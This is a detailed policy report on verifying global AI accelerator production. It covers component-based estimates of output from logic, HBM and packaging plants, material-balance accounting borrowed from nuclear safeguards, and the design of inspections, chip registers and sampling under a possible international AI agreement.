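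Epoch AI's component estimates don't cover these chips and can't be used to calculate how many shipped in 2026. The logic figures do indicate how many could go uncounted. About 65 dies the size of the RTX PRO 6000's fit on a wafer. At yields of 50 to 85 per cent, which Epoch AI considers typical of advanced nodes, 1 per cent of the wafers that didn't go to the four designers' accelerators in 2025 could have supplied 1.1 to 1.9 million such GPUs. Each would be much weaker than a B300, but a developer who wanted to avoid a limit on HBM-based accelerators could buy them in bulk.

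Chips that use HBM but avoid CoWoS are easier to catch, because inspectors at the memory plants would still record their stacks. Intel's EMIB-T had barely begun production by the end of 2026, so its volume that year was probably small, but it may grow. Google has reportedly booked three million TPUs with Intel for 2028. Broadcom, which works with Google on the TPU, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the Intel booking would nearly equal a full year of shipments at that rate.

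If inspectors could begin in only one layer, the memory plants would be the best choice. Three companies make nearly all the HBM outside China, most of it in one country, and nearly all of it goes into AI chips. Inspectors could count HBM stacks equally well whether TSMC, Intel or Samsung packages them. HBM also made up 60 per cent of what the four designers spent on chip components in 2025, so buyers and sellers already have good reason to keep careful records. Inspectors would need access to the packaging plants next, to learn how many stacks went into each accelerator. Inspecting the logic fabs would take the most work for each accelerator found, but they are the only place to catch chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

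| Checkpoint | Concentration index | Sites in production | Four designers' share of output, 2025 | What inspectors there would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabs | At least 8,100 for advanced nodes | 4 (TSMC only) | 10–12% | AI dies declared as other chips; AI chips made on older nodes |
| HBM plants | About 3,910 | 8 | About 90%, rising to 97% in the last quarter | Chips with on-chip, graphics or low-power memory |
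| Packaging plants | Probably close to 10,000 | 11 | About 87% of CoWoS | Chips that need no advanced packaging; work at packagers outside the agreement |

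## Estimating AI chip output from component counts

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron don't publish how many HBM stacks they ship, and TSMC doesn't publish how many accelerator dies or packages it makes. Outsiders have to infer these quantities from revenue, prices and the value of inventory in company accounts. Epoch AI has done this in detail for the accelerators of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2024 and 2025. An auditor with plant records could skip most of Epoch AI's steps and compare part counts directly.

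### Epoch AI's method

For each component, Epoch AI estimates how much the world's plants supplied and how much the four designers used. It estimates the designers' use from the number of accelerators sold and the parts needed to make them. It then subtracts this from the total supply and lists the remainder as "Other".

Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer gives about 400,000 wafers. Dividing that by TSMC's share of advanced capacity gives a world total of about 445,000.

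For packaging, it takes analysts' year-end figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity and draws a straight line between them. This assumes that TSMC added capacity at a steady pace.

Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars. Micron put the whole market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. To split the annual figure into quarters, Epoch AI divides one maker's quarterly HBM revenue by that maker's market share. Micron, for example, reported nearly $2 billion of HBM revenue for its quarter ending in August 2025. At a market share of 21 per cent, that revenue implies a market of about $9.5 billion, which is also Epoch AI's figure for the third quarter.

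The estimate of use starts with company accounts. Nvidia and AMD report revenue for whole divisions, so Epoch AI converts it into chip counts using estimated selling prices and an assumed mix of models. Estimating Google's TPUs requires more assumptions, because the revenue appears in the accounts of Broadcom, its design partner. Broadcom forecast $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue for one quarter of 2026. Epoch AI subtracted 40 per cent for networking chips and assigned 85 per cent of the rest to Google, which left $5.46 billion. From this, it estimated that Google received 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter of 2026.

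The next step is to move each chip's parts back to the time when the plants made or used them. Epoch AI's accounts of its method all place packaging and memory about eight weeks before the sale. For logic, the lag is 16 weeks in its analysis of 2025 shares, 12 in its *FAQ* and 10 in its full methodology. The 10-week lag runs from the finished wafer, because TSMC books its revenue when wafers ship. These differences have a large effect when the industry is growing. Epoch AI's estimate of component spending rose by an average of 27 per cent a quarter from early 2024 to late 2025. If output grew that fast, six extra weeks of lag would change the estimate by about 12 per cent.

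Sales figures also leave out chips that companies have made but not sold. In January 2026, Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory: $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 per cent of this to GPUs and divides that amount by the estimated cost of making each chip. It assumes that half of the GPU raw materials, by value, are HBM and that 70 per cent of the unfinished chips have entered packaging.

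In April 2025, the US government restricted exports of the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of unsold H20s as a result. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per chip, that is 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Independent reports gave the same range, which suggests that the cost estimate is about right.

Epoch AI then converts chips into wafers:

wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

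About 60 dies the size of the B300's fit on one wafer, enough for 30 accelerators if every die worked. With a die yield of 70 per cent and a packaging yield of 98 per cent, a wafer supplies nearly 21 accelerators, so a million B300s need about 49,000 wafers. Epoch AI's range for die yields is 50 to 85 per cent. A million B300s would need 68,000 wafers at the low end of that range and 40,000 at the high end.

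The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A computer picks a value for every input, choosing values near the most likely one more often, and calculates the result. It repeats this 10,000 times. Epoch AI reports the median and the range containing the middle 90 per cent of results.

### The weakest inputs

The table gives some of the ranges in Epoch AI's model. All the rows are inputs except the last, which is an intermediate result.

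| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a 3 nm wafer | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| TSMC's share of capacity at 5 nm and below | 85% | 90% | 95% |
| HBM as a share of Nvidia's GPU raw materials | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Nvidia's unfinished chips that have entered packaging | 55% | 70% | 82% |
| AI accelerators' share of AMD's stock | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| Google TPUs, first quarter of 2026 | 261,000 | 441,000 | 628,000 |

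The range for AMD's stock is very wide but has little effect on the world total, because AMD makes far fewer accelerators than Nvidia. Errors in the estimated number and mix of chips sold are more serious, because every later step multiplies them. If Epoch AI mistook a B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, for a B300, it would overstate that chip's HBM by half.

The final ranges are narrower than some of the inputs would suggest. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI's central estimate of memory's share of component costs in the last quarter of 2025 was 63 per cent. The interval is 60 to 67 per cent if only memory costs are uncertain, and 54 to 73 per cent if every component's uncertainty is included.

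The ranges are best treated as minimum widths, partly because the analysis of 2025 shares draws each input independently, so a high guess for one input often cancels a low guess for another. If several guesses are wrong in the same direction, the true error could be larger than the simulation shows. In about 5 per cent of the simulation's draws for 2025, the four designers also used more HBM than the world supplied, which is impossible.

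Other analysts' estimates are mostly close to Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 187,000. For Google in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 96,000 and Epoch AI 81,000, perhaps because JP Morgan counted some of Broadcom's other customers. SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS capacity agree with Epoch AI's, but they are weaker support because Epoch AI also used SemiWiki's figures for total capacity.

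Prices go out of date quickly, as TSMC's results for the third quarter of 2026 show. 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, gives total revenue of $46.72 billion, with 3 nm making up 33 per cent of wafer revenue. A year earlier, TSMC (2025) reported revenue of $33.10 billion and a 3 nm share of 23 per cent. Epoch AI's figure of $6.64 billion for 3 nm in that earlier quarter implies that wafers brought in about 87 per cent of total revenue.

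If that proportion still held, 3 nm wafers earned about $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $20,000 each, that is about 670,000 wafers. But TrendForce (2026) reports a Wedbush estimate that TSMC started 150,000 of these wafers a month in the first half of the year and would reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. Even the higher rate gives only 540,000 wafers a quarter, and TSMC would have had to charge about $25,000 for each to earn $13.4 billion. Either the price has risen well above Epoch AI's range, or the capacity estimate is too low.

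HBM prices are changing faster still. TrendForce expects the average price to rise from $1.74 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.84 in 2027 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*). A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so its price would rise from about $500 to about $1,100.

Estimating accelerator output from forecast HBM sales requires the right year's price. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron had expected the HBM market to reach about $100 billion in 2028, but by mid-2026 expected it to pass that level in 2027. At eight stacks per accelerator, $100 billion would buy about 200 million stacks at the 2026 price, enough for 25 million accelerators, but only 90 million stacks at the 2027 price, enough for 11 million. Using the 2026 price for 2027 sales would therefore more than double the estimate of output.

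### Korean export statistics as a check

Public customs data can be used to check HBM sales without relying on what companies tell investors. Because Samsung and SK hynix finish their HBM in different provinces, Bernstein could estimate each company's sales from regional export statistics. 권 reports that Bernstein's October 2026 estimates for the third quarter were $8.7 billion for Samsung, up 33 per cent from the previous quarter, and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, up 11 per cent.

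Working backwards gives second-quarter sales of about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK hynix. Counterpoint's shares for the same quarter, 33 and 50 per cent, would make Samsung's sales only two-thirds of SK hynix's. If SK hynix's figure is right, the two methods differ by about $2 billion on Samsung's sales.

Some of the difference may come from timing. A company can book a sale in one quarter and export the goods in another, and exports can bunch at the end of a quarter. In September 2026, exports from SK hynix's provinces were nearly double August's. Export figures also leave out stacks that stay in South Korea for packaging and don't cover Micron, which makes its HBM elsewhere.

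Estimating the number of HBM stacks from export weight would be risky. Samsung's exports in September were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK hynix's. Bernstein took this as a sign that Samsung's HBM4 had become more competitive, but did not conclude that Samsung's prices were four times as high.

Dollar estimates give a rough ceiling on accelerator output. Bernstein's two estimates add up to $16.3 billion for the third quarter. At TrendForce's average price for 2026, that would buy about 33 million 36-gigabyte stacks, enough for about four million accelerators with eight stacks each. At $2 per gigabit, it would buy enough for about 3.5 million. Such an estimate could show that a declaration of two million accelerators was badly wrong, but it is too rough to detect one that left out 100,000.

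Outside estimates have already revealed one large discrepancy. Epoch AI could not attribute $2.65 billion of HBM from the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of that quarter's world supply, to the four American designers. Samsung's shipments to Chinese stockpilers that December, which Epoch AI values at about $1.4 billion, account for about half of the unattributed HBM.

### A material balance

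Auditors inside the plants could count parts instead of dollars. They would draw up a material balance, which compares the parts that went in with the products, scrap and remaining stock. Nuclear inspectors use the same method for uranium and plutonium. They add receipts to the opening stock, subtract everything that left the plant, and compare the result with the stock they find. They call any difference "material unaccounted for".

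Suppose a chip company declares that it made 1,000,000 accelerators in a year, each with eight HBM stacks. The finished chips contain eight million stacks. If the packaging yield was 98 per cent, the company lost some stacks in failed packages, so it needed 8,000,000 ÷ 0.98, or about 8.16 million. The memory makers report delivering 8.8 million. That leaves about 637,000 stacks unexplained, enough for another 78,000 accelerators at the same yield.

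A gap of that size doesn't prove that the company is hiding chips. The table shows how large each innocent cause would have to be to explain the whole gap by itself.

| Explanation | What would account for the whole gap | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 637,000 more unused stacks at the end of the year than at the start, or 26 days of deliveries | Stock counts at every warehouse on the first and last days |
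| Scrap | A packaging yield of 90.9%, with 100,000 rejected packages | The rejected packages, or proof of their destruction |
| Lag | Output growing by about 63% a year, with eight weeks between packaging and shipment | Dated records that link batches of stacks to finished chips |
| Returns | The company sent back 7.2% of deliveries and the makers replaced them | Return and credit notes at both companies |

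Growth in stock is a plausible explanation for the gap. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that Nvidia held about $1.4 billion of HBM as raw material in January 2026, roughly three weeks' worth at its average rate of use in 2025. But this stock would explain some of the gap only if it had grown during the year, because a company that held 637,000 spare stacks throughout the year would have used as many as it received.

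Stocks of finished chips can cause the same confusion if a company declares its sales instead of its production. Reuters reported that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s, an older GPU, in stock at the end of 2025. That is nine times the number of accelerators missing in the example. A declaration should therefore count chips when they pass their final test.

Scrap is harder to check because the evidence may no longer exist. At a 98 per cent yield, the company would have rejected about 20,000 packages, so it would need to show inspectors another 80,000 to explain the whole gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments could buy broken AI chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them for use in an unmonitored facility. The same arrangement at a packaging plant would give inspectors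 an independent count of rejects.

The lag causes no gap if output is steady, because as many stacks are waiting at the end of the year as at the start. In a growing industry, more are waiting at the end. Growth of 20 per cent a year would account for about 243,000 of the missing stacks, and growth of 63 per cent would account for all of them. Growth that fast is possible, since HBM revenue nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

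Inspectors would have to check that the company didn't count the same memory stacks under two explanations. A stack in a half-finished package is part of the lag, but the company may also list it as unfinished inventory. A full count on the closing date would settle both figures, if it covered the packaging plant, any contractors and shipments in transit from the memory makers.

### How yield limits what inspectors can see

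The expected number of stacks depends on the yield. If the yield in the example were 97 per cent instead of 98, the company would have needed about 84,000 more stacks, so an error of one percentage point could hide about 10,000 accelerators. Epoch AI gives a yield range of 95 to 99 per cent for CoWoS-S and somewhat lower yields for CoWoS-L. Even at 95 per cent, 379,000 of the stacks in the example would remain unexplained.

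Inspectors need a rule for deciding when a gap in the balance is too large to be a mistake. The usual approach is to estimate the balance's standard error, σ, which is how far the balance typically falls from zero when nobody is cheating. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that the same loss is easier to distinguish from normal variation when σ is smaller. If the separate errors are independent, σ is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

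If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the gap exceeds 1.64σ, they will accuse an honest company about 5 per cent of the time. Under the same rule, they will catch a diversion 95 per cent of the time only if it is at least about 3.3σ. The table applies these thresholds to the example, with standard errors fixed at 50,000 stacks for the stock count and 0.2 per cent for deliveries. Only the error in the yield varies.

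| Standard error of the yield | σ of the balance | Smallest diversion caught 95% of the time | In accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percentage points | 56,000 stacks | 183,000 stacks | 22,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 99,000 stacks | 325,000 stacks | 40,000 |
| 3 percentage points | 255,000 stacks | 840,000 stacks | 103,000 |

With an error of one point, the gap of 637,000 stacks would be more than six times σ and almost certainly real. With an error of three points, the gap would still trigger the alarm, but a true diversion of that size would go undetected about one time in five. In the first row, most of the remaining error comes from the stock count, so a better yield figure would hardly help.

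Repeating the balance every month doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Burr, Bonner and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*. Random errors, such as an occasional miscount, tend to cancel over many months, but a systematic error, such as a reported yield that is always one percentage point too low, adds up. A company that wanted to hide chips would prefer a systematic error, because no single month would look unusual.

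Nuclear inspectors have met the same difficulty at large plants. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not meet its own detection goals at plants that process plutonium in bulk, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*. The more material a plant handles, the more can go missing within a small percentage error. Likewise, if factories make ten million accelerators a year, a one-point error in the yield could leave about 100,000 of them undetected.

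Inspectors can count chips one by one, which is a major advantage over auditing plutonium. In principle, a packaging plant could record what happened to every stack, so inspectors would not need to estimate the yield. How close they could come to this in practice depends on what they could measure on site.

The world total is far less precise. Koopmanschap and Barten draw up a global balance of AI chips from Epoch AI's figures. They expect that investigators could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a known owner, leaving about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. But a million is only 5 per cent of the estimated 20.2 million chips produced, so a 5 per cent error in the production estimate could double the limit or reduce it to zero. They also conclude that, if a government actively concealed its facilities, inspectors could not rule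 out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Most of the detection limits in the table above fall within that range, even before adjusting for the B300 being much faster than the H100.

### Using three counts together

Besides memory, the company would have needed about 159,000 logic dies and about 80,000 extra package starts to build the 78,000 missing accelerators. These figures assume two dies per accelerator and allow for packaging losses. Inspectors could look for each of these surpluses separately.

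If auditors found too many memory stacks but the right number of dies and packages, the most likely explanation would be a stockpile of memory. If they found a surplus of stacks and dies but not of packages, the extra parts might be waiting for packaging capacity, or the company might have sent them to an undeclared packager. A surplus of all three would mean that a plant had started assembling the extra packages. The company would then have to show auditors either the rejects or the finished chips.

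Three counts do less to reduce ordinary error. If the errors in stock and deliveries were independent and of similar relative size for each part, averaging the three counts would cut them by about 40 per cent. But a mistake in the packaging yield affects all three counts in the same way, because a failed package wastes its dies and its memory together. With a one-percentage-point error in the yield, averaging would lower the smallest diversion inspectors could reliably catch only from 40,000 accelerators to about 36,000. Inspectors would gain more from counting chips after packaging, for example from final test records or deliveries to server makers.

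The extra counts are more useful against deliberate lies. If a company falsified one set of records, inspectors with only that set might never find out. If each of three sets independently had an 80 per cent chance of exposing a diversion, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.2³, or over 99 per cent. With two sets, it would be 96 per cent.

For most frontier accelerators, two independent counts are more realistic than three, because TSMC could adjust its logic and packaging records to agree. A chip that Intel packages would come closer to three.

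## What an audit of a declared plant would involve

Each count in the previous section starts from the plant operators' own records. An audit would check those records against things the operator can't easily falsify, such as the building, the machines and the traffic at the gate. Nearly all the methods proposed for such audits come from nuclear arms control. No international inspectorate has yet tried them on a chip plant.

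### How the proposal took shape

The idea began as a way to enforce rules on AI training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that inspectors examine a random sample of AI chips for evidence of forbidden training runs. A fair sample requires a complete list, so the scheme needed a directory of every chip and its owner. A consortium of governments would add chips to the directory at the fabs and update it whenever a chip changed owners.

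Shavit spent about a page on the fabs and left the details to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). An appendix to that paper lists the ways a government or company could hide chips and pairs each with methods from nuclear inspections. Baker offers it as proof that such checks are possible and says it is "not a policy suggestion".

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted treaty language for the idea in November 2025. Under Article VI of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments would accept monitoring of logic and HBM fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. A council led by the United States and China could also cap annual production.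 The article leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of a relevant plant to an unwritten annex.

Other papers treat the plants as part of a larger system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), published four months before the MIRI draft, describes tracking chips from manufacture to destruction as one of several ways to rule out hidden data centres. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Six included tracking of chip production, but only three included inspections of fabs.

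### The declaration and the building

An audit would start with the operator's declaration. A packaging plant would list its buildings, production machines and contractors, and its opening stock of dies, memory stacks and finished packages. It would then report output, scrap and shipments at regular intervals. Checking the declaration alone would reveal only obvious false claims, such as more output than the listed machines could produce. The declaration is still useful because it commits the operator to specific figures before inspectors arrive.

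The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthens that commitment with mailbox declarations. The operator enters each receipt and shipment in a log that it can't alter later, and keeps the items on site for an agreed time. Inspectors may arrive during that time and compare the items with the log, so an operator who leaves out a batch risks being caught. Short notice also helps. According to Baker, governments that accept the IAEA's stricter rules, known as additional protocols, agree to admit inspectors with two hours' notice instead of 24.

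Inspectors would next compare the operator's drawings with the building to check for an undeclared production line inside a declared plant. The IAEA calls this design information verification and begins it during construction, when hidden rooms and pipes are easiest to spot. Modern fabs carry wafers between machines in sealed pods on overhead tracks, so inspectors could follow the tracks and ask about any that led somewhere not shown on the drawings. They would have to repeat these checks because TSMC often converts and moves its equipment.

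The IAEA also publishes guidelines on designing plants that are easy to inspect. Seven of the sites counted earlier in this report have not opened yet, and their owners could plan for cameras and counting points now, which would cost less than adding them to a working cleanroom later.

### Machines and purchases

An operator could truthfully declare every machine but underreport what the machines produced. Baker suggests detecting this with instruments on the machines or their power supply.

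Inspectors could convert machine counts into output more easily at a packaging plant than in a logic fab. In a fab, each wafer passes through the lithography machines dozens of times, and the number of passes depends on the design, so inspectors would need the recipe for every product to convert exposures into wafers. In a packaging plant, a bonding machine normally places each die or memory stack once, and a test machine handles every finished package. Counters on these machines would reveal understated output without requiring inspectors to know anything about the circuits.

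An operator might fear that a foreign device on a production machine could steal recipes or sabotage the line. Baker and colleagues address the same worry about sensors in data centres by suggesting that both sides approve one simple design, scan the devices before use and take a random few apart. Interruptions are a bigger concern. In estimating inspection costs, Baker assumes that instruments can measure a fab's output while it runs, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. At a large nuclear plant, a full inventory can take ten inspectors one to two weeks, and the plant usually has to shut down. Chip plants run day and night, so their operators could not accept such a shutdown every year.

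If an operator tampered with the counters, a material balance based on its suppliers' sales could still expose the tampering. Orders for production equipment could also reveal machines missing from the declaration. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a precedent for monitoring purchases. It required Iran to get approval through the UN Security Council for a wide range of nuclear-related imports.

Purchases of memory stacks and very large package substrates are far more useful to track than purchases of blank wafers or chemicals, which every kind of chip needs. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the tracking of materials and components as only moderately feasible, partly because raw materials may not be specific enough to AI.

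### The gate

Inspectors at the plant's perimeter would look for finished chips the operator had left out of its shipping records, and could also catch undeclared machines being brought in. The best-known precedent comes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987 to ban a whole class of missiles. The treaty entered into force in June 1988, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*.

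The United States and the Soviet Union each kept inspectors at the gate of one plant in the other country. According to the US defence agency DTRA, American inspectors watched a factory in Votkinsk, Russia, that had made SS-20 missiles. Soviet inspectors watched one in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The inspectors could not enter the factories. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists lists what they could do, which was to patrol the perimeter, install monitoring equipment, watch the exits continuously and inspect departing railcars.

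Votkinsk still made missiles that the treaty allowed, so the Americans had to tell permitted missiles from banned ones without opening them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they used CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, and a December 1989 memorandum set out its requirements and installation, along with rules for patrols, radios and measurements.

Even so, the two sides disagreed in March 1990 about whether CargoScan was ready, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. Lifflander (2015), writing in *The Moscow Times*, calls the episode a rare low point for the treaty. The two sides resolved it with technical changes that met Soviet concerns and kept the machine effective, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that it was working by the end of the month. Negotiators of a chip audit could avoid a similar dispute by agreeing in advance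 how to test each instrument and whether shipments may leave while one is not working.

Governments sustained gate monitoring under the INF Treaty for 13 years, until May 2001. Chips would be harder to monitor than missiles. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. Baker treats 10,000 AI chips as enough for a serious violation, and that many accelerators would probably fit in one van, so inspectors would have to check parcels, waste and staff bags as well as lorries. They would also learn little about a chip's function from an X-ray image. They would do better to scan a serial number on every package and compare it with the day's shipping list.

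### Serial numbers and custody

Shavit notes that makers often burn a serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it electronically or by eye. If every accelerator had one, inspectors would notice when two plants declared the same chip, or when an owner showed them the same chip at two sites. But they could miss a chip that never received a number, so the plant would have to issue numbers under inspection, and the total issued would have to match the count from the test machines.

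Custody records would track shipments between plants. In Shavit's scheme, each company signs for the wafers, dies or chips it receives, and if any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible. These records would reveal a diversion between, for example, a fab in Arizona and a packaging plant in Taiwan, even if both had declared their output honestly.

The MIRI draft extends custody to the data centre. Governments would give at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, inspectors could watch the transfer, and each government would update its register of chips every 90 days. Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s could stay outside monitored facilities, and governments would make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor their sale. A buyer with 625 front companies could collect 10,000 H100s in lots of 16. No single lot would break the rule, so inspectors would need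 sales records to notice.

An owner at the end of the chain could claim to still have chips that it had passed on. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask the owner to produce those chips. Baker suggests a minimum holding period so that the owner could not say that missing chips had just been shipped. An owner could also report working chips as destroyed. To prevent this, inspectors could watch the destruction, or the owner could store discarded chips under supervision until they were obsolete.

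### Tried in practice, or only proposed

A chip audit could plausibly need to work on the scale of the nuclear inspectorate. The MIRI draft quotes IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. A seal shows that someone has opened a container or cabinet, but doesn't prevent it. At a chip plant, seals could reveal tampering with counters, stored rejects and crates in transit.

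Baker found no case in which a country had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's full safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never did. This is encouraging, but it could mean either that the checks deter cheating or that countries that cheat prefer other routes. The IAEA's known failures involved undeclared plants, which call for different methods.

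Governments also station inspectors in private businesses at home. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present. Those inspectors work for the company's own government, but a chip plant would have to admit inspectors who might work for a rival government.

| Check | What inspectors or companies already do | What is only proposed for chips |
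|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Governments declare more than 700 nuclear facilities to the IAEA | Rules on which plants and machines to declare |
| Layout | The IAEA checks nuclear plants against their drawings | Repeated checks in cleanrooms where the equipment changes |
| Instruments | The IAEA runs unattended sensors; chip makers log their own production | Sealed counters on bonding and test machines |
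| Purchases | Iran's imports went through an approval channel | Matching sales of memory and substrates with plants' records |
| Gate | Inspectors watched Votkinsk and Magna for 13 years | Searches for goods small enough to carry |
| Serial numbers | Chip makers number their products | A register that rival governments share |
| Custody | Companies keep shipping records | Signed records from wafer to installed server |

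Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin physical inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs within a year. They call their feasibility ratings rough, and the ratings assume strong political will. A trial at one packaging plant would test the ratings better than further papers could, particularly the assumption that inspectors can count the plant's output without slowing production.

### How many chips to check

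Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the register are missing from their declared locations. A randomly chosen chip is in the right place with probability 1 − f, so n random checks all miss the violation with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, that probability has to fall to 10 per cent, which gives:

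n = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − f)

Baker applied this formula to a world with 2.5 billion AI chips, a deliberately extreme assumption. If a serious violation needed 100,000 of them, f would be 0.004 per cent and inspectors would have to check about 58,000 chips a year. If 10,000 chips were enough, they would have to check about 580,000. For comparison, Baker guesses that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year during inventories, and 25,000 seals.

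Today's stock is far smaller. With the 20.2 million accelerators that Epoch AI counts, the results are:

| Chips missing | Share of the stock | Checks for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 464 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,650 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 46,500 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 465,000 |

Koopmanschap and Barten call the 20.2 million "chips", but they use the figure to limit the size of hidden clusters, which they measure in H100-equivalents, so it may be a measure of computing power. The sample size depends only on the ratio of missing chips to the total, so it stays the same as long as both are in the same unit. If the total is in H100-equivalents and the average chip is twice as powerful as an H100, there are only about 10 million physical chips, and finding 10,000 missing ones would take about 2,300 checks.

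The checks would need a modest number of inspectors. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so five could do 4,650 checks in a year. If the agreement required them to find missing chips within a month, they would have to repeat the sample every month, which would take 56 inspectors. Shavit's own scheme would need more, about 232 for a stock of 10 million chips, because inspectors would also have to find traces of a particular training run. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

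These numbers depend on a nearly perfect register. Technicians replace and move chips all the time, so suppose one entry in a thousand is wrong by accident. A sample of 4,650 would turn up about five innocent discrepancies, compared with about two from a diversion of 10,000 chips. Inspectors would have to investigate each discrepancy before accusing anybody, and could spend most of their time on clerical mistakes.

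Sampling also can't find a chip that was never on the register, however many chips inspectors check, which is why the register depends on the count at the plants.

### Objections to the claim that it is workable

Most advocates are optimistic because there are so few plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, calls a chip registry feasible in the near term and notes that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nm in 2023. That figure excludes memory and packaging plants, but this report's earlier count, which includes them, is similar at 20 sites. Inspecting so few sites would be affordable, but the inspections may not be acceptable or accurate.

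An audit would need to protect trade secrets, because TSMC makes chips for competing companies that trust it with their designs. Inspectors could do most of their counting without seeing those designs. If they needed to know what a chip was for, they could ask the foundry, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that foundries already have considerable insight into customers' designs. Inspectors could also be escorted at all times, as nuclear inspectors are.

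Yields are harder to protect, because anyone who counts the packages started and finished can calculate the yield. One remedy would adapt an idea that Baker and colleagues propose for testing AI models. An offline computer that both sides trust would compare the measurements with the declaration and report only whether they agree. That should satisfy many companies, but inspectors would need to see the underlying figures whenever the two disagreed.

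At a plant that mostly makes other chips, inspectors would need to tell which ones are AI accelerators. Only about a tenth of advanced logic wafers went into the four main designers' accelerators in 2025. The MIRI draft argues that AI chips are easy to recognise by their large memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication. But the memory isn't attached until packaging, so inspectors at the fab would have to rely on the circuits. Die size would rule out phone chips, but some server and networking chips are as large as accelerators.

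Random sampling would help here too. If 1 per cent of the wafers declared as other products secretly held accelerator dies, inspectors would need to examine 230 of them, drawn from the whole year's output, for a 90 per cent chance of finding one that did. If the share were 0.1 per cent, they would need to examine about 2,300, but the hidden wafers would equal less than 1 per cent of declared accelerator wafers in 2025. The foundry could supply a description of each design for inspectors to compare with the wafers. US rules already require attestations about the performance of logic chips at 16 nm and below, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*.

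A false description would also involve many people. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip's design normally needs several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Inspectors could interview the staff who approved the change.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracking fails, governments can halt the production of new AI chips, but a halt is harder to verify at a fab that also makes other chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests verifying a shutdown with satellite images and electricity data, which would work for a fab that closed completely. A fab that stopped making AI dies but continued to make phone chips would look much the same from outside as before, so inspectors would still have to go in.

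The main plants outside China are in the United States and in countries aligned with it, namely Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China would have to believe a count from plants its rivals control, and those rivals would have to admit inspectors China trusted. The INF arrangement was easier to accept because each side let the other monitor the gate of one plant. A chip agreement could be similarly reciprocal only if China opened its own plants to inspection.

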